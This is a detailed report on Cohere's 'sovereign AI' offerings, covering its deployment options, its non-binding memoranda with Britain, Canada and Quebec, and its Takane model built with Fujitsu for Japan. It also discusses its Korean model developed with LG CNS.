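# Cohere's sovereign-AI agreements with Britain, Japan, Germany and other countries

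## What Cohere means by sovereign AI

Cohere is a Canadian company that builds large language models, AI systems that read and write text, and sells them to businesses and governments. Researchers with roots at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, founded it in Toronto in 2019. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models (Goldman, 2026, *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*). Cohere does not intend its products for personal, family or household use. Its main products are Command, a family of language models, and North, a workplace application that uses such models to search an organisation's files and carry out tasks.

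Cohere markets its products abroad as "sovereign AI". Its foreign dealings include a non-binding memorandum with Britain in June 2025, a Japanese model called Takane built with Fujitsu, and a merger with the German company Aleph Alpha. Strictly, the term means AI that a state or organisation can run and govern without depending on a foreign provider, but few people use it that way. In a Stanford survey of the market, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found people applying it to national language-model projects, domestic chip factories and rules that keep data inside a country.

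### Renting and owning

Gomez argues to governments that a country using AI through another company's service is renting it and can lose access. In June 2026 the US government moved to restrict foreign access to Mythos, a model from the American laboratory Anthropic. That month, in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*, Gomez (2026) proposed three tests of whether a country controls its AI. First, the country should be able to adapt the model to its needs and decide how and when the model changes. Second, the infrastructure should be inside the country, and no outside company should be able to access the hardware or software. Gomez says a regional data centre does not guarantee this. Third, the country should be able to move the same system between clouds or onto its own machines, and keep it running if an outside supplier shuts down.

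These tests are demanding, but a Canadian supplier can pass them in Berlin or Tokyo because none of them concerns who owns the supplier. In November 2026 Cohere described sovereign AI as customers keeping ownership of "their data, infrastructure, and operations", a list that does not include the model. Cohere also calls itself the world's leading sovereign AI company, but nobody has assessed that description, according to Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*.

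Governments outside the United States and China still have reasons to consider Cohere's offer. The two countries hold 90% of the world's computing power, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Nolan (2026), *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*. Goldman describes a growing sense among American allies, since Donald Trump's re-election, that Washington's interests no longer match theirs. Most of these middle powers cannot afford to train a leading model, so a supplier that comes from another middle power and hands over its model looks like a way to avoid depending on American or Chinese AI.

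### Four questions in one word

"Sovereign" can involve several separate questions. The first is where the data sits, known as data residency. The second is who operates the system, meaning who holds the administrator's passwords, installs the updates and can turn it off. The third is jurisdiction, meaning whose courts and authorities can give the provider orders, wherever its machines are. The others are who owns the provider and who owns the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Using a data centre in Frankfurt, for example, settles only the data's location.

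Jurisdiction matters here largely because of an American statute, the CLOUD Act of 2018. American courts could already issue warrants, on probable cause, for electronic communications containing evidence of a crime, but it was disputed whether those warrants covered data stored abroad. Congress settled the question while a Microsoft case about it was before the Supreme Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that a provider must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored. Congress did not define those words, and *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) discusses that gap.

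The Act can apply to companies that aren't American. According to Inside Privacy (2019), a court can serve a European provider's American subsidiary, and the order can cover files at the foreign parent if the subsidiary controls them. The Act concerns disclosure, which is a separate risk from losing access to a model altogether, as in the Mythos episode. An arrangement that protects against one may not protect against the other.

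### How customers can run the models

The simplest option is Cohere's shared cloud service. Customers send prompts over the internet to infrastructure that Cohere manages for many customers. Cohere logs prompts and answers and normally deletes them after 30 days, but its safety and security staff may read them if they detect possible misuse. Customers can switch off training on their prompts, and some can get approval for "zero data retention", under which Cohere logs no prompts. Customers are renting in Gomez's sense, because Cohere keeps control of the model. The company's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* lets it change the service, and suspend or revoke access "at any time, for any reason".

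Model Vault, which Cohere launched in January 2026, gives each customer dedicated, isolated infrastructure that Cohere runs. Customers choose a model and a region, but Cohere's *Model Vault Overview* lists only the United States, the European Union and Canada, not Britain or Japan. Cohere retains no prompts by default. In the Standard version, though, the data is readable in the machine's memory while the model processes it, so the customer has to trust Cohere and the cloud operator not to look.

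An Encrypted version removes most of that need for trust. The hardware decrypts prompts only inside a sealed environment, and neither Cohere nor the cloud operator holds the keys. The customer's software checks a cryptographic proof of the hardware and code before it sends anything. Cohere argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* that it would have no readable text to produce if a court demanded the prompts. Outsiders can still see which model a customer calls, when, and how much data passes. The operator can also stop the environment, so encryption does not protect a customer from losing access to the model. The product is in beta and, according to Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview*, runs only in the United States for now, so European customers who want Cohere's strongest hosted protection against American access must send their encrypted data there.

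In a private deployment, the customer runs the software. It can use an isolated part of a commercial cloud such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, where Cohere receives no prompts and the customer installs new versions itself. Customers who buy through a reseller may lose support if they put off updates, because their standard terms don't require the reseller to support a release more than two updates old. A customer using a commercial cloud depends on the cloud company, which owns the machines and can shut them off. In its *Private Deployment Overview*, Cohere calls data protection in such a cloud "somewhat less rigorous" than on the customer's own premises.

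The remaining option is to run the model on the customer's own servers, which the customer can disconnect entirely from the internet. Gomez told Nolan that Cohere has no remote access to such systems and cannot revoke the service. Nobody outside the organisation sees its prompts. The customer still needs chips, electricity, staff to run the system, and Cohere or another supplier for the next model. American companies sell something similar. Meinhardt and colleagues describe disconnected versions of Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, which mostly serve defence and other sensitive users.

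### A ministry and its case files

Suppose a ministry wants summaries of confidential case files. It starts with a Cohere model on an American cloud company's AI platform, in that company's data centre in the ministry's own capital city. The cloud company, not Cohere, hosts and manages the model. A year later, the ministry moves the work to disconnected servers in its basement.

| | American cloud, local data centre | The ministry's own servers |
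|---|---|---|
| Where does the data sit? | In the country | In the building |
| Who operates the system? | The cloud company, which can also withdraw it | Ministry staff |
| Whose law binds the provider? | Local law and American law, so a CLOUD Act warrant can reach the files | Canadian law binds Cohere, and American law may too, but Cohere never holds the files |
| Who owns the provider and the weights? | The cloud company's shareholders own the operator; Cohere owns the weights | Cohere's shareholders own the supplier; Cohere owns the weights and the ministry has a licensed copy |

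Microsoft has conceded the legal exposure in the middle column. Heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that Anton Carniaux, the head of legal affairs at Microsoft France, told the French Senate there was no guarantee that data from French public bodies would never go to American authorities. PPC Land adds that he testified under oath on 10 June 2025. His testimony concerns what the law allows and is not evidence that such a transfer has happened.

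The move to the basement fixes this because Cohere would have nothing to hand over if served with a warrant. It also makes the ministry entirely responsible for security, and a badly run system in the basement may leak more than a well-run cloud. The bottom row of the table hardly changes.

### Objections to the pitch

The servers in the basement will probably contain American chips. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) lists the minimum hardware for its current flagship model as two Nvidia H100s or one of the newer B200s. Cohere also used Nvidia's software to train the model. American export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. New controls would not stop a disconnected server already running, but they could stop the ministry from replacing or enlarging it. Gomez does not deny the dependence. He says that few countries will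 have every layer of the technology at home and that they need "multiple partners for those layers". That is a reasonable general policy, but both minimum hardware options for Command A+ use Nvidia chips.

Cohere's own American ties raise a different worry. Nvidia and other American investors hold stakes in the company, and it has offices in San Francisco and New York. A shareholding does not by itself expose a customer's data to a warrant, but an American office might if the people there control the data, according to Inside Privacy's account of subsidiaries. Cohere's best answer is that in a private deployment it has no prompts to hand over. American export controls can still reach a European ministry through the Canadian company's contract terms. Cohere's reseller licence of July 2026 requires customers to obey applicable American export controls, and lets Cohere suspend or terminate access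 if it reasonably determines that their use may break them.

The same licence conflicts with the talk of ownership. Cohere's products are "not 'sold'" to the customer, and the licence is revocable and lasts only as long as the subscription. Cohere can audit the customer on ten days' notice, and can terminate if the customer leaves a material breach uncorrected for 14 days. The customer must then delete the software within five days. Ontario law governs any dispute, which goes to Toronto's courts. Gomez is right that Cohere has no technical means of revoking an offline system, but this contract lets it revoke the right to use one. A government that kept using the model after that would find it still worked, but might be sued. Large public buyers may well negotiate better terms, but a reseller's customer starts from these standard ones.

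In May 2026 Cohere released the weights of Command A+ under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, modify and use them commercially for free, and whose copyright permission is irrevocable. VentureBeat reported that the release was a first for the company. The earlier Command A Reasoning had open weights for non-commercial use only, according to The Decoder. A ministry that downloads Command A+ has most of what ownership would give it, but it has no such assurance about Cohere's next model, and North remains a licensed product.

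Goldman writes that Cohere has struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have spent billions on talent, chips and data centres. When Command A+ came out, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, in *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026), scored it at 37 on its Intelligence Index, level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The company introduced a new version of the index in October 2026, so later scores are not comparable with that 37. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Command A+* listed the model at 6 on the new version, the highest score of any Cohere model but below the median of 23 for open-weight models of similar size.

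The median is the more awkward comparison for Cohere, because a ministry can run those other open-weight models on its own servers with much the same control, which it cannot do with the leading laboratories' closed models. Cohere itself hosts several of the open-weight models in Model Vault, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Some governments will refuse Chinese models, but they will still have others to choose from.

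Cohere replies that performance has to improve together with security and cost, and that a model must be able to run entirely inside the customer's environment. Command A+ is fast and needs little hardware for its size. At its launch it also ranked first on a test of avoiding invented answers, though it got only 9% of the questions right and mostly declined to answer. This caution could make it more useful for summarising case files, where the ministry supplies the facts, than its overall score suggests, although the test measured recall and not summarising. The low overall score is harder to dismiss for long, independent office or coding tasks, which count heavily in the new index.

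Mistral, in Paris, also makes this offer. It presents itself as a non-American alternative and releases open-weight models that customers can run on their own infrastructure, sometimes fully offline. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, led a $2 billion investment in September 2025 that valued Mistral at $14 billion, according to Goldman. Being French also gives Mistral an advantage with European governments that care most about who owns their supplier.

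## Britain's non-binding memorandum of June 2025

On 15 June 2025 Gomez met the British and Canadian prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Mark Carney, in Ottawa. Cohere announced agreements with both governments that day, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. Each was a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of shared intent that usually has no legal force and involves no payment. In its announcement, Cohere (2025) wrote that the two countries "will leverage" its technology to strengthen government services and national sovereignty.

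Britain published its more modest text the next day. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), which does not use the word "sovereign", the parties agree to explore what AI tools could do for government.

### What the two sides agreed

Cohere's main partner was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry in charge of AI policy. Under the heading of public services, Cohere and DSIT "will partner to explore" how AI could help civil servants, which could include streamlining administration or improving the analysis of health data. Future work "may involve" two government teams in developing and piloting tools across departments: the Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, and the Incubator for AI, a team of engineers.

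The firmest promise, on talent, is that Cohere will give its latest models and expert support to fellows on two DSIT programmes that had yet to start. AI Pioneer was to teach researchers from other fields AI skills to use on a problem in their own field. AI Global was to bring AI researchers from overseas to work in Britain. An outsider could check whether Cohere kept this promise, which is hard to do for the rest of the memorandum, although the text doesn't specify how many fellows will get access or for how long.

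Cohere and the government will work together on the science, best practice and standards of AI security. This may include "exploring research collaborations" with the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced models. Possible subjects are society's resilience, the changing abilities of models, and technical safeguards. The memorandum does not commit Cohere and the government to any joint research with the Institute.

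The defence heading is the vaguest and potentially the most contentious. The two sides will exchange good practice and explore ways to support the "ambitious, safe, and responsible" use of AI in defence. This might include training and "informing the development of policy positions", though it is unclear whose positions these are. If Cohere is to advise the government on defence policy, it would help shape the policy that governs the sales it hopes to make to the armed forces.

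The memorandum ends by stating that it is voluntary, not legally binding and "without prejudice to any binding agreements", and that it does not prejudice future procurement. Either side can therefore withdraw, and neither could sue the other for failing to explore something. Any separate contract between them applies on its own terms. DSIT has no duty to buy from Cohere, and Cohere has no formal advantage over a rival when a department invites bids.

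The memorandum contains no budget, deadlines or measures of success, and no terms on where data would be stored, who would operate a system, or whether Britain would hold a copy of the model weights. A later contract could settle all of this, and there is little reason to do so before a department has chosen what to use. But without these terms, the memorandum gives Britain no more control over its AI than it had before. A department that wanted to use Cohere's models and keep its data in Britain would probably need a private deployment, since Model Vault has no British region.

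### What followed

In March 2026 an MP asked how many of DSIT's AI memoranda and service agreements were with companies based in Britain. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), did not give the number in his written answer, *Government Departments*. He named five companies with memoranda, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic, and said they all had headquarters or a significant office in the country. He gave examples of OpenAI's and DeepMind's work in Britain but none of Cohere's.

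The one sign of a sale is in *Cohere triples its London base* (Young, 2026), which lists DSIT among Cohere's British customers, along with Reuters and the Aston Martin Formula One team, but does not specify what the department bought. A search of Britain's public award notices found none naming Cohere. DSIT may still have bought through a reseller, in which case the notice might name only the reseller, or it may be using something from Cohere without paying for it.

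Searches also found no published joint research by Cohere and the AI Security Institute. The institute has written about its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models are far more capable than Cohere's and so a more obvious priority. But it has also published on the risks of open-weight models, and Cohere's Command A+ is one. Cohere and the institute may have worked together privately. It is unclear whether any fellow has used a Cohere model, and Narayan did not mention the fellowships in his answer.

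In June 2026 Cohere (2026) announced that its London office would move to 100 New Oxford Street, nearly tripling its floor space. The number of staff will grow much less. Young reports that Cohere has about 80 people in London and that the new building has room for up to 100. Narayan welcomed the move and called Cohere's focus on sovereign AI "exactly the kind of capability we are building in Britain". It is hard to credit the memorandum with these jobs, because OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding in London too, and Cohere has chosen Paris as its hub for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to Sifted.

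Britain has meanwhile begun to spend money on what it calls sovereign AI, and the first contracts have gone to companies other than Cohere. Wraight (2026), in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, reports that both winners are British. Young describes a separate £500 million Sovereign AI unit that backs "home-grown firms". If "sovereign" means home-grown, Cohere doesn't qualify, even if it runs its models on the government's own servers.

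The department that agreed the memorandum may no longer exist in the same form. In September, a House of Commons committee addressed a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to Narayan at the Cabinet Office and a new department covering business, innovation, science and trade. Such a reorganisation could easily stall the memorandum, which has no deadlines or budget.

### Britain's memoranda with other AI companies

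Most of the Cohere memorandum's text is standard. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) came four months earlier and ends with almost the same disclaimer, as does the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). Nvidia agreed two memoranda, one about skills and one about telecoms research. In the telecoms memorandum, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI and Advanced Connectivity* (2025), the parties mostly "intend" to do things, whereas Cohere and DSIT "will" do them. The parties to the Nvidia memorandum also explicitly leave resources and timelines to later agreements.

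| Company | Published in 2025 | Work with the AI Security Institute | Defence | Uses of "sovereign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 February | Will continue existing research | No mention | None |
| Nvidia (telecoms) | 9 June | No mention | No mention | None |
| Cohere | 16 June | May explore research | Separate heading | None |
| OpenAI | 21 July | May expand existing partnership | One possible area for projects | Three |

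Oddly, the memorandum about sovereignty is the one with the American company. OpenAI and DSIT say they support Britain's goal "to build sovereign AI in the UK", which they explain as Britain continuing to drive AI research and taking an active part in developing the technology. A country could do both and still depend on a foreign provider, which by Gomez's tests would be renting.

These similar texts have led to quite different results. Anthropic says DSIT selected it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, which will start by helping people find work and training. The Government Digital Service appears to have advertised this project publicly in August 2025, even though Anthropic had a memorandum. The notice on Find a Tender (2025), the government's procurement site, gave the contract an estimated value of £0 and a term of one year.

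OpenAI's memorandum had a slower start. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that DSIT had run no trials under it after seven months, citing the department's reply to a freedom of information request. The reply covered only DSIT. In another answer that month, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice. Asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had agreed to "specific, measurable deliverables", Narayan cited projects but gave no measures. Baroness Lloyd (2026) said in the Lords answer *DeepMind* that many of DeepMind's commitments were still in their early phases.

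Anthropic's pilot shows that an agreement this loose can lead to a project. It seems to have mattered that officials had a particular service in mind and advertised for help with it. No such project is public for Cohere.

### Canada, Quebec and Saab

Canada's agreements with Cohere go further than Britain's. Its June 2025 memorandum resembled Britain's but also covered building data centres in Canada, for which Ottawa had already committed C$240 million. When a second memorandum followed in August, ministers said in the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) that they would explore using AI across the federal government and build up Canada's ability to export it. The second memorandum was also non-binding, and Ottawa had awarded no contracts under it when it was signed, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement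 with Cohere to explore AI uses*.

Contracts followed within months. Canada's federal IT department is paying C$339,000 for a one-year licence, starting in November 2025, to use Cohere's Command A model in CANChat, the government's internal assistant. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere's tech for its internal AI assistant*, reports that the model runs on government-approved machines in Canada and that about 11,500 employees had signed up for CANChat. Not all of them use Cohere's model, because CANChat also offers models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. In March 2026 the industry department began a one-year subscription to Cohere's North for C$965,790, according to the official notice, CanadaBuys' *PR22111*.

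Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, told Hemmadi that the memoranda "are leading toward contracts". The order of events is consistent with that, but Cohere already had federal business. It had won a contract with Canada's cyber intelligence agency before the June memorandum, and the industry department was testing a Cohere model for summarising parliamentary committee meetings before the August one. Ottawa also has a reason to buy from Cohere that London lacks, because Cohere is a national champion in which Ottawa has taken an equity stake (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*).

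Quebec's memorandum of June 2026 promises the least. The province described it as exploratory, with no financial implications, and said it was not a contract. It covers workshops and discussions about how the public service might use AI. McLauchlan (2026), in *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government*, suggests that the province, criticized for cost overruns on four health software contracts, may want to define a project properly before buying one.

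Cohere also has an MoU with Saab, the Swedish defence company, to advance AI for its GlobalEye surveillance aircraft. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* mentions the MoU briefly and gives no terms. Saab is a manufacturer, so even if the work succeeds, no government would use the result until an air force bought aircraft containing Cohere's technology.

### Are such memoranda worth signing?

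Ministers defend these agreements as a low-commitment way to learn about AI. Joël Lightbound, who signed Canada's August memorandum, said that working with home-grown companies helps the government "better understand and harness" the technology. France-Élaine Duranceau, the Quebec minister responsible, said that working with Cohere would lead to informed decisions. This is a reasonable case for Britain too. DSIT gave up some staff time but kept its freedom to buy from anyone, and in return Cohere promised DSIT's fellows models and expert help. Solomon's press secretary, Sofia Ouslis, told BetaKit that a company gains credibility abroad when a government considers its products. Ottawa wants that credibility for a Canadian exporter, but Britain benefits much less from it.

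Critics see such memoranda as publicity. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* remarks that a partnership like OpenAI's "sounds nice for elected officials" but binds nobody. Tarek Nseir, a co-founder of Valliance, the consultancy that made the freedom of information request, said that public trust will erode if the government's flagship partnerships show no visible progress. Valliance sells AI consulting and has an interest in the government moving faster, but judging by what is public, the complaint applies to Cohere's memorandum at least as well as to OpenAI's.

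Another objection is that a memorandum gives one company access to government that its competitors lack. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere wants to sell AI tools to the Canadian and British governments*, treated the June agreements as part of Cohere's push into the public sector. Engadget worried that officials who come to depend on a company's tools will favour it when they make policy. An expert quoted in the University of Ottawa's *Canada partners with Cohere to explore AI in the public service* thought that Canada had probably chosen Cohere by a systematic process, but found the choice hard to assess without seeing the company's proposal. The expert also warned against committing to one technology while the field is changing so fast.

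Canada's purchase of North shows how this could happen without anyone breaking a rule. The government awarded the contract without competition, officially because of "exclusive rights". Once a department has decided that it wants North, there may be no other supplier to invite. Officials make that choice before the contract stage, while they are testing products, and a company with a memorandum is well placed to take part in those tests. No public evidence shows that the memorandum led to this purchase, or that Cohere has had such an advantage in Britain. Narayan answered the general concern by saying that DSIT has a commercial strategy for AI that supports start-ups and smaller British firms. A request like Valliance's, but about Cohere, would at least establish whether DSIT has run any trials.

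## Takane, the Japanese model built with Fujitsu

Unlike its agreement with the British state, Cohere's best-known agreement in Japan is with a company, Fujitsu, the country's largest digital services provider. Fujitsu develops a Japanese-language model called Takane with Cohere and sells it to businesses and public bodies. Customers sign any contract for Takane with Fujitsu.

### The agreement of July 2024

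On 16 July 2024 Fujitsu (2024) announced that it had made "a significant investment" in Cohere and that the two companies would develop a Japanese model for private clouds. Fujitsu did not give the amount, but the investment was part of a US$500 million funding round, according to BetaKit's *Fujitsu launches Cohere-powered Japanese LLM for enterprise use*.

Fujitsu also became the exclusive worldwide provider of the services it develops with Cohere, so a Japanese ministry that wants Takane has to get it from Fujitsu. As Fujitsu described it, the exclusivity covers only these joint services, which leaves Cohere free to sell Command and North directly in Japan.

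On 13 November 2026 Cohere (2026) announced plans for a Japanese subsidiary and a programme to train and certify local partners. It also intends to offer Model Vault, its hosted service, on machines in Japan, so that prompts and answers stay in the country, though Cohere would still run the service. Cohere calls Japan one of its fastest-growing markets and mentions customers in the public sector and advanced manufacturing, without naming them.

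### How the companies made Takane

Cohere trained Command R+, a multilingual model, from scratch. Fujitsu then trained it further on Japanese. Fujitsu argues that general-purpose models struggle with the language because it mixes several scripts, often omits the subject of a sentence and has an elaborate system of honorifics.

Fujitsu offers to tune Takane further on a customer's own data. The customer can also connect the model to its documents through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. One use described in Fujitsu's *Takane* is putting medical records in order. For example, if a note reads "symptoms appeared the next morning", the model can work out the date from the patient's admission date.

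Tuning and retrieval affect confidential data differently. Retrieval leaves the documents in the customer's own store, where the customer can correct or delete them. Tuning changes the model's weights, so a tuned copy may retain some information from the customer's files, and it matters who holds that copy. In a private deployment, the copy runs in the customer's own environment, but Fujitsu did not disclose in the 2024 announcement who owns Takane's weights or what would happen to them if the partnership ended.

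When Takane went on sale on 30 September 2024, Fujitsu (2024) advertised "the highest Japanese language proficiency in the world". Its launch summary cited a "world-class score" on JGLUE, a set of Japanese language-understanding tests, but did not give the number. JGLUE's tasks include deciding whether one sentence follows from another and answering questions about a passage, which are weak evidence of whether a model can write a tactful letter to a taxpayer. Fujitsu also claimed leading results in syntax and other areas, but these were its own claims about 2024 models and don't show how Takane compares with today's.

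Fujitsu now describes Takane's base more loosely as the Cohere Command series, and the model comes in versions with 32 billion and 111 billion parameters. The larger version is the same size as Command A, Cohere's successor to Command R+, so Fujitsu probably built it on that model. Fujitsu also advertises that Takane needs an eighth of the resources of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but its source for this is a Cohere blog post about Command A.

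### The memory a private deployment needs

A customer that runs Takane on its own servers has to buy chips with enough memory to hold the model's weights. Command R+ has 104 billion parameters, and CodeNote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies* gives about the same number for the original Takane. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights take up 208 GB. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the customer would need at least three.

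Storing each parameter with fewer bits, known as quantization, reduces the memory in proportion:

| Version | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Takane, about 104 billion parameters | 208 GB | 104 GB | 52 GB | 13 GB |
| Larger recent version, 111 billion | 222 GB | 111 GB | 55.5 GB | 13.9 GB |
| Takane 32B, 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB |

These figures cover only the weights. The chips also need memory for the text the model is processing, and the amount grows with the length of the documents and the number of simultaneous users.

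In September 2025 Fujitsu (2025) announced that it could compress models to 1 bit per parameter, cutting memory use by 94% and tripling their speed while keeping 89% of their accuracy. The memory saving comes from storing each parameter in 1 bit instead of 16. Keeping the accuracy is harder, and Fujitsu (2025) credits an algorithm called Quantization Error Propagation, which deals with rounding errors that carry over from one layer of a model to the next.

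Two months later Fujitsu (2025) wrote that it had applied the technique to Takane, and that compressed models were "still maintaining their accuracy". That is generous, since a model that answers 80 questions in 100 correctly would answer about 71 if it kept 89% of its accuracy. A ministry might accept this for sorting letters, but probably not for checking who is entitled to a benefit.

Four bits may be a better compromise. Cohere tested this on a 111-billion-parameter model built with the South Korean company LG CNS, and reported the results in *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026). Going from 8 bits to 4 let the model fit on one H100. Its score fell from 68.6 to 67.9 on a Korean knowledge test and from 69.3 to 66.0 on translated competition mathematics, but rose slightly on another mathematics test. Cohere did not finish testing how well the 4-bit version used software tools. Takane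 may behave differently, but a model that runs on one chip with almost full accuracy is more attractive than one that takes up 13 GB and keeps 89% of its accuracy.

Fujitsu also uses distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. According to Fujitsu's *Takane Enterprise LLM with Generative AI Reconstruction*, the smaller model can be more accurate than the original. This is plausible when the smaller model specialises in a narrow task, but it does not mean the model is better in general.

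### Takane in the Japanese government

Japanese ministries must read public comments on draft rules, and a controversial draft can attract many thousands. In 2025 a central government agency, which Fujitsu (2026) did not name, tried Takane on comments it had already received. The model sorted comments totalling about 120,000 characters into support and opposition and summarised them in about ten minutes. It also found the relevant clause of the draft for over 80% of the comments.

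According to Fujitsu, officials at the agency confirmed that the system was effective. But the company gave no error rate for the sorting, and up to one comment in five went to the wrong clause or to none, so somebody would still have to check. Fujitsu writes that the whole process can take more than a month, but that includes drafting replies and settling the government's position, which Takane did not do in this test. The company planned to turn the pilot into a service for drafting policy and legislation by fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027.

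NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research, has paid for a version of Takane that helps detect disinformation. According to a project summary from ABCI, a Japanese AI supercomputing service, researchers trained the 111-billion-parameter model on news, social media posts and examples of false information. It then beat GPT-4 and GPT-5 on three tasks, including judging a post's stance. The result supports Fujitsu's argument for specialised models, but it comes from a research project and does not show that an agency uses the system.

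Takane's most important test is in Gennai, the AI platform that Japan's Digital Agency runs for civil servants. In December 2025 the agency invited Japanese companies and research institutes to offer their models for a trial. According to the agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), suppliers had to provide their models free for the fiscal year starting in April 2026, though the agency was considering whether to pay for the cloud. The models also had to run on the Government Cloud, securely enough to handle information at the middle of the government's three confidentiality levels.

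Officials also tested each applicant's model with 50 questions the company had not seen, and watched as it answered. One sample question asked for the main provisions of a 2018 "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty", which does not exist, to check whether the model would invent them. Others covered administrative law, Japanese grammar and the government's official positions.

Japan's Digital Agency selected Takane 32B and six other models in March 2026, and by the end of May it had signed contracts for five of the seven, including Takane, according to its *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026). About 100,000 civil servants could use Gennai by then, and the agency planned to extend it to 180,000, but these figures don't show how many people used Takane. Gennai's ordinary chat function offered three versions of Anthropic's Claude and one Amazon model, all American.

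Takane has to compete with other models. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes blind comparisons in which staff choose the answer they prefer without knowing which model wrote it. The agency scheduled these for September to November 2026, in its own offices and several ministries. People may prefer a fluent answer to a correct one, so the comparisons alone cannot establish which model is more reliable. The agency said it would also consider reliability and cost.

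The agency planned to publish a summary of the results in winter 2026 and to start paying for the best models from fiscal 2027. It wants government orders to give Japanese developers steady demand. That would make the state an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose orders bring a supplier revenue and credibility. So far Fujitsu has a place in a trial, which is more than Cohere is publicly known to have in Britain, but the agency has not promised to buy anything.

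### Whether a Canadian base counts as Japanese

The Digital Agency classes Takane as a domestic model, and Cohere repeated the label in its November announcement. The agency's rules required a model "developed in Japan". Applicants had to explain how their model met this requirement and declare whether they had built it from scratch or on another language model. A foreign base model therefore had to be disclosed but did not disqualify an applicant. The seven successful models included one that the Japanese companies KDDI and ELYZA had adapted from Meta's Llama, according to Customer Cloud (2026), which made one of the seven. The KDDI and ELYZA model was not among the five contracts in May.

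Human Science, a Japanese company that sells data services for training AI, uses the word more strictly. It reserves "pure domestic" for models built from scratch around Japanese, and explicitly excludes foreign models that have been trained further. The company has a commercial interest in the distinction, but the minister in charge of the Digital Agency drew a similar one when he opened the competition. He praised PLaMo Translation, from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, because it isn't based on a foreign model and its developers did everything from design to training in Japan.

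Whether it matters that Takane is built on a Cohere model depends on why the government wants domestic models. The agency wants models that suit Japanese vocabulary and respect Japanese culture. Fujitsu's extra training addresses that directly, and the blind comparisons should give some idea of how well it worked. The agency also wants to strengthen Japan's AI industry. Buying Takane would support Fujitsu's work on tuning and compression, but Cohere would keep the experience of training a large model from scratch and would presumably get a share of the money.

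A policy text from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications defines "AI sovereignty" as autonomy, the ability to replace one system with another, and resistance to being cut off. None of these requires a Japanese base model. The government intends to develop a platform that can choose among Japanese and foreign models for each task and switch to another if a supplier fails or withdraws.

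Takane does fairly well by this definition. In the Gennai trial it runs on Sakura Cloud, the only Japanese-developed service in the Government Cloud, so a Japanese company holds both the data and the machines. Cohere could refuse to license its next model to Fujitsu, but that would not switch off a copy already running. If the two companies stopped working together, Fujitsu could still build on Command A+, which is openly licensed.

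It seems fair to call Takane domestic in the sense that a Japanese company adapts it, supplies it and is responsible for it. But it would be misleading to cite Takane as proof that Japan can produce such a model alone, for which PLaMo is better evidence.

### South Korea and LG CNS

Cohere has a similar partner in South Korea, LG CNS, the LG group's IT services company. In March 2025, LG CNS agreed to adapt North for Korean companies and to tune Cohere's language model for Korean and for finance (The Korea Times, 2025). The two companies have since developed models with 7 billion, 32 billion and 111 billion parameters, according to *Is “Lucky Goldstar” Making a Comeback with AI?* (Shin, 2026). Two of those sizes match Takane's, which suggests that Fujitsu and LG CNS start from the same Cohere models.

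The largest is the model from the 4-bit test, and Cohere has published far more about how it works than Fujitsu has about Takane. The researchers started from Command A and found that it solved Korean mathematics problems better when it reasoned in English. On one competition test, it scored 69.3% when reasoning in English and 50.9% in Korean. They therefore trained it to reason in English and answer in Korean. At first, about 12% of its final answers to Korean questions were in the wrong language, but a penalty during training brought this below 1%. The researchers acknowledge that some cultural or specialist knowledge may be easier to express in Korean, and leave native Korean reasoning for future work.

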